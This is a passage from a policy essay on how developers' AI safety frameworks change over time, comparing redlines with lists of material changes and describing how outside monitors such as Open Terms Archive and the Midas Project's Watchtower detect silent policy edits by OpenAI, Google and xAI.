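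Labelling the direction of each change is harder. A company's lawyers won't want it to write "weaker" beside a safety commitment, because the label could be quoted in court. Sometimes the direction is also unclear, as when Meta allowed the release of some high-risk models but demanded more evidence about their safeguards. The law could permit the label "mixed" if the developer printed the old and new wording side by side. A developer might then call everything mixed, but Zhu needed that label for fewer than one in five altered commitments, which gives regulators a rough benchmark for spotting overuse. A redline avoids this objection, but readers then have to work out the direction themselves.

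A duty to list changes could also produce lists of trivial edits if developers risk a fine for omitting a material change but no penalty for including a moved comma. Redlines make this worse because they mark every edit. Zhu acknowledges that developers might comply in form alone by publishing redlines without flagging the material edits. Here too, the solution is probably a short list of material changes, accompanied by the full redline.

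Someone would still have to decide which changes belong on the short list. Zhu's coders had a codebook for this, but developers and regulators have no shared definition. The EU Code helps a little, because its glossary treats the items after "including" as the minimum that a term covers, much as Zhu does. New York may be able to go further, because the RAISE Act gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A redline largely avoids this problem, because readers can see every edit and judge for themselves.

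Some text should stay secret, because a framework that described exactly how a company protects its model weights would help thieves. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A lawyer quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expected developers to redact frameworks more heavily than public reports on individual models.

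A redline does not show changes to redacted text, since a blacked-out paragraph looks the same before and after a revision. In a list of changes, the developer could write "We relaxed one of the redacted requirements on physical security" without revealing the requirement. In the EU, the AI Office can compare the full texts.

The most serious objection is that developers might promise less. A company that commits to a review "every six months" may later have to report a weakening. It could avoid this by committing only to "regular" reviews, which would let it change its review practice almost freely without changing the text. A redline would expose a weakening of the six-month commitment just as an enumeration would.

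Legal duties already seem to have some effect of this kind. Anthropic's compliance framework is thinner than its voluntary policy, if Gallagher's description is fair, and Microsoft's new twelve-month interval matches the minimum in both SB 53 and the Code. But companies have many reasons to simplify a document. The penalty for breaking a framework also seems more likely than a duty to list changes to discourage specific promises.

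Gallagher proposes that someone other than the developers write minimum standards. In American accounting, a non-profit board writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, so a company can't loosen the rules that its auditors apply. She also reports the opposing view of the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength. A duty to enumerate changes is compatible with either view. It leaves developers free to choose their commitments and requires them only to report what they change.

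### How outside monitors work

Outside monitors compare the documents themselves, so they can find changes that a developer leaves out of its account. The process usually has four steps:

1. Capture: a program downloads a page at fixed times, strips out menus and other clutter, and stores the text with the date.
2. Comparison: the program sets the new text beside the last stored copy.
3. Alert: if the two differ, the program notifies someone.
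4. Judgement: a person decides whether the change matters and may ask the company about it.

For the first of these steps, Open Terms Archive runs a collection that covers the policies of generative AI providers. It has checked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since 11 November 2025, which is about 41,000 checks a year (56 × 2 × 365). If one check in a thousand raised a false alert because of a website redesign or a loading error, someone would have to dismiss about 41 false alerts a year.

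The collection lets researchers, journalists and the public study how providers regulate the use of their products. The University of Bremen's Platform Governance Archive already reuses the data. The collection is useful for detecting silent changes mainly as a source of baselines, because a provider that overwrites a policy can't erase a copy held elsewhere.

Of the 50 documents that Zhu could retrieve for the study, 14 came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that stores copies of web pages. Those 14 included both of Meta's files labelled version 1.1, which allowed Zhu to compare them.

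The Open Terms Archive collection has gaps. It records English-language terms for the European Union from a server in Bremen, so it could miss a change that a provider makes only for American users. It could also miss a text that appears and disappears between checks. Captures sometimes break, and the project asks volunteers to help restore "failing terms". A broken capture produces no change alerts, so unless the system reports the failure, the policy can appear unchanged. The hospital's amiodarone alert went unrepaired for years for much the same reason.

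### What Watchtower has found

The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower relies more on judgement. It logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and its staff look for conduct that breaks the written rules. Zhu notes that Watchtower has no formal measure of silent change and does not report how consistently its staff classify what they find. The Midas Project also argues for stricter regulation, so its conclusions deserve the same scrutiny as the companies' own.

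One of Watchtower's cases concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI announced "associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

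OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear. The framework's text had not changed, so software comparing two versions would have found nothing, and a person had to compare page 29 with the framework to notice the issue.

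Another case may involve an unannounced change of model. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

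A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that its existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, since giving the same model more time to work can also produce a large gain in performance. The Silent Updates Scorecard found that developers don't let outsiders link a running model to a particular evaluation, so users couldn't check which explanation was right.

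Watchtower also recorded that xAI explained releasing Grok Code Fast 1 despite the company's limit on lying by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding models often do. By her account, xAI's published limit had no stated exception for coding, so readers learned of this interpretation only after the release.

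### What monitors cannot see

A monitor can compare only what it can obtain. SB 53 requires a framework to describe a developer's approach to testing, for example, but the developer can keep the detailed test instructions private. The developer can also change a system prompt it has never published. Outsiders may notice that the model behaves differently, but they can't compare the prompts.

The AI Office has better access than outside monitors do. Under the Code, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures up to date and supply them on request. They must also keep track of key decisions in managing systemic risk. The Office could ask for the descriptions from before and after a change, but it would first need a reason to suspect one, which a monitor's alert could provide.

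Readers can also learn little about intent from a policy's text. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on why the company gave up its binding commitments in version 3.0. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Someone comparing versions 2.2 and 3.0 could have found every commitment that Anthropic dropped, but would have learned about the pressure only because Karnofsky chose to describe it.
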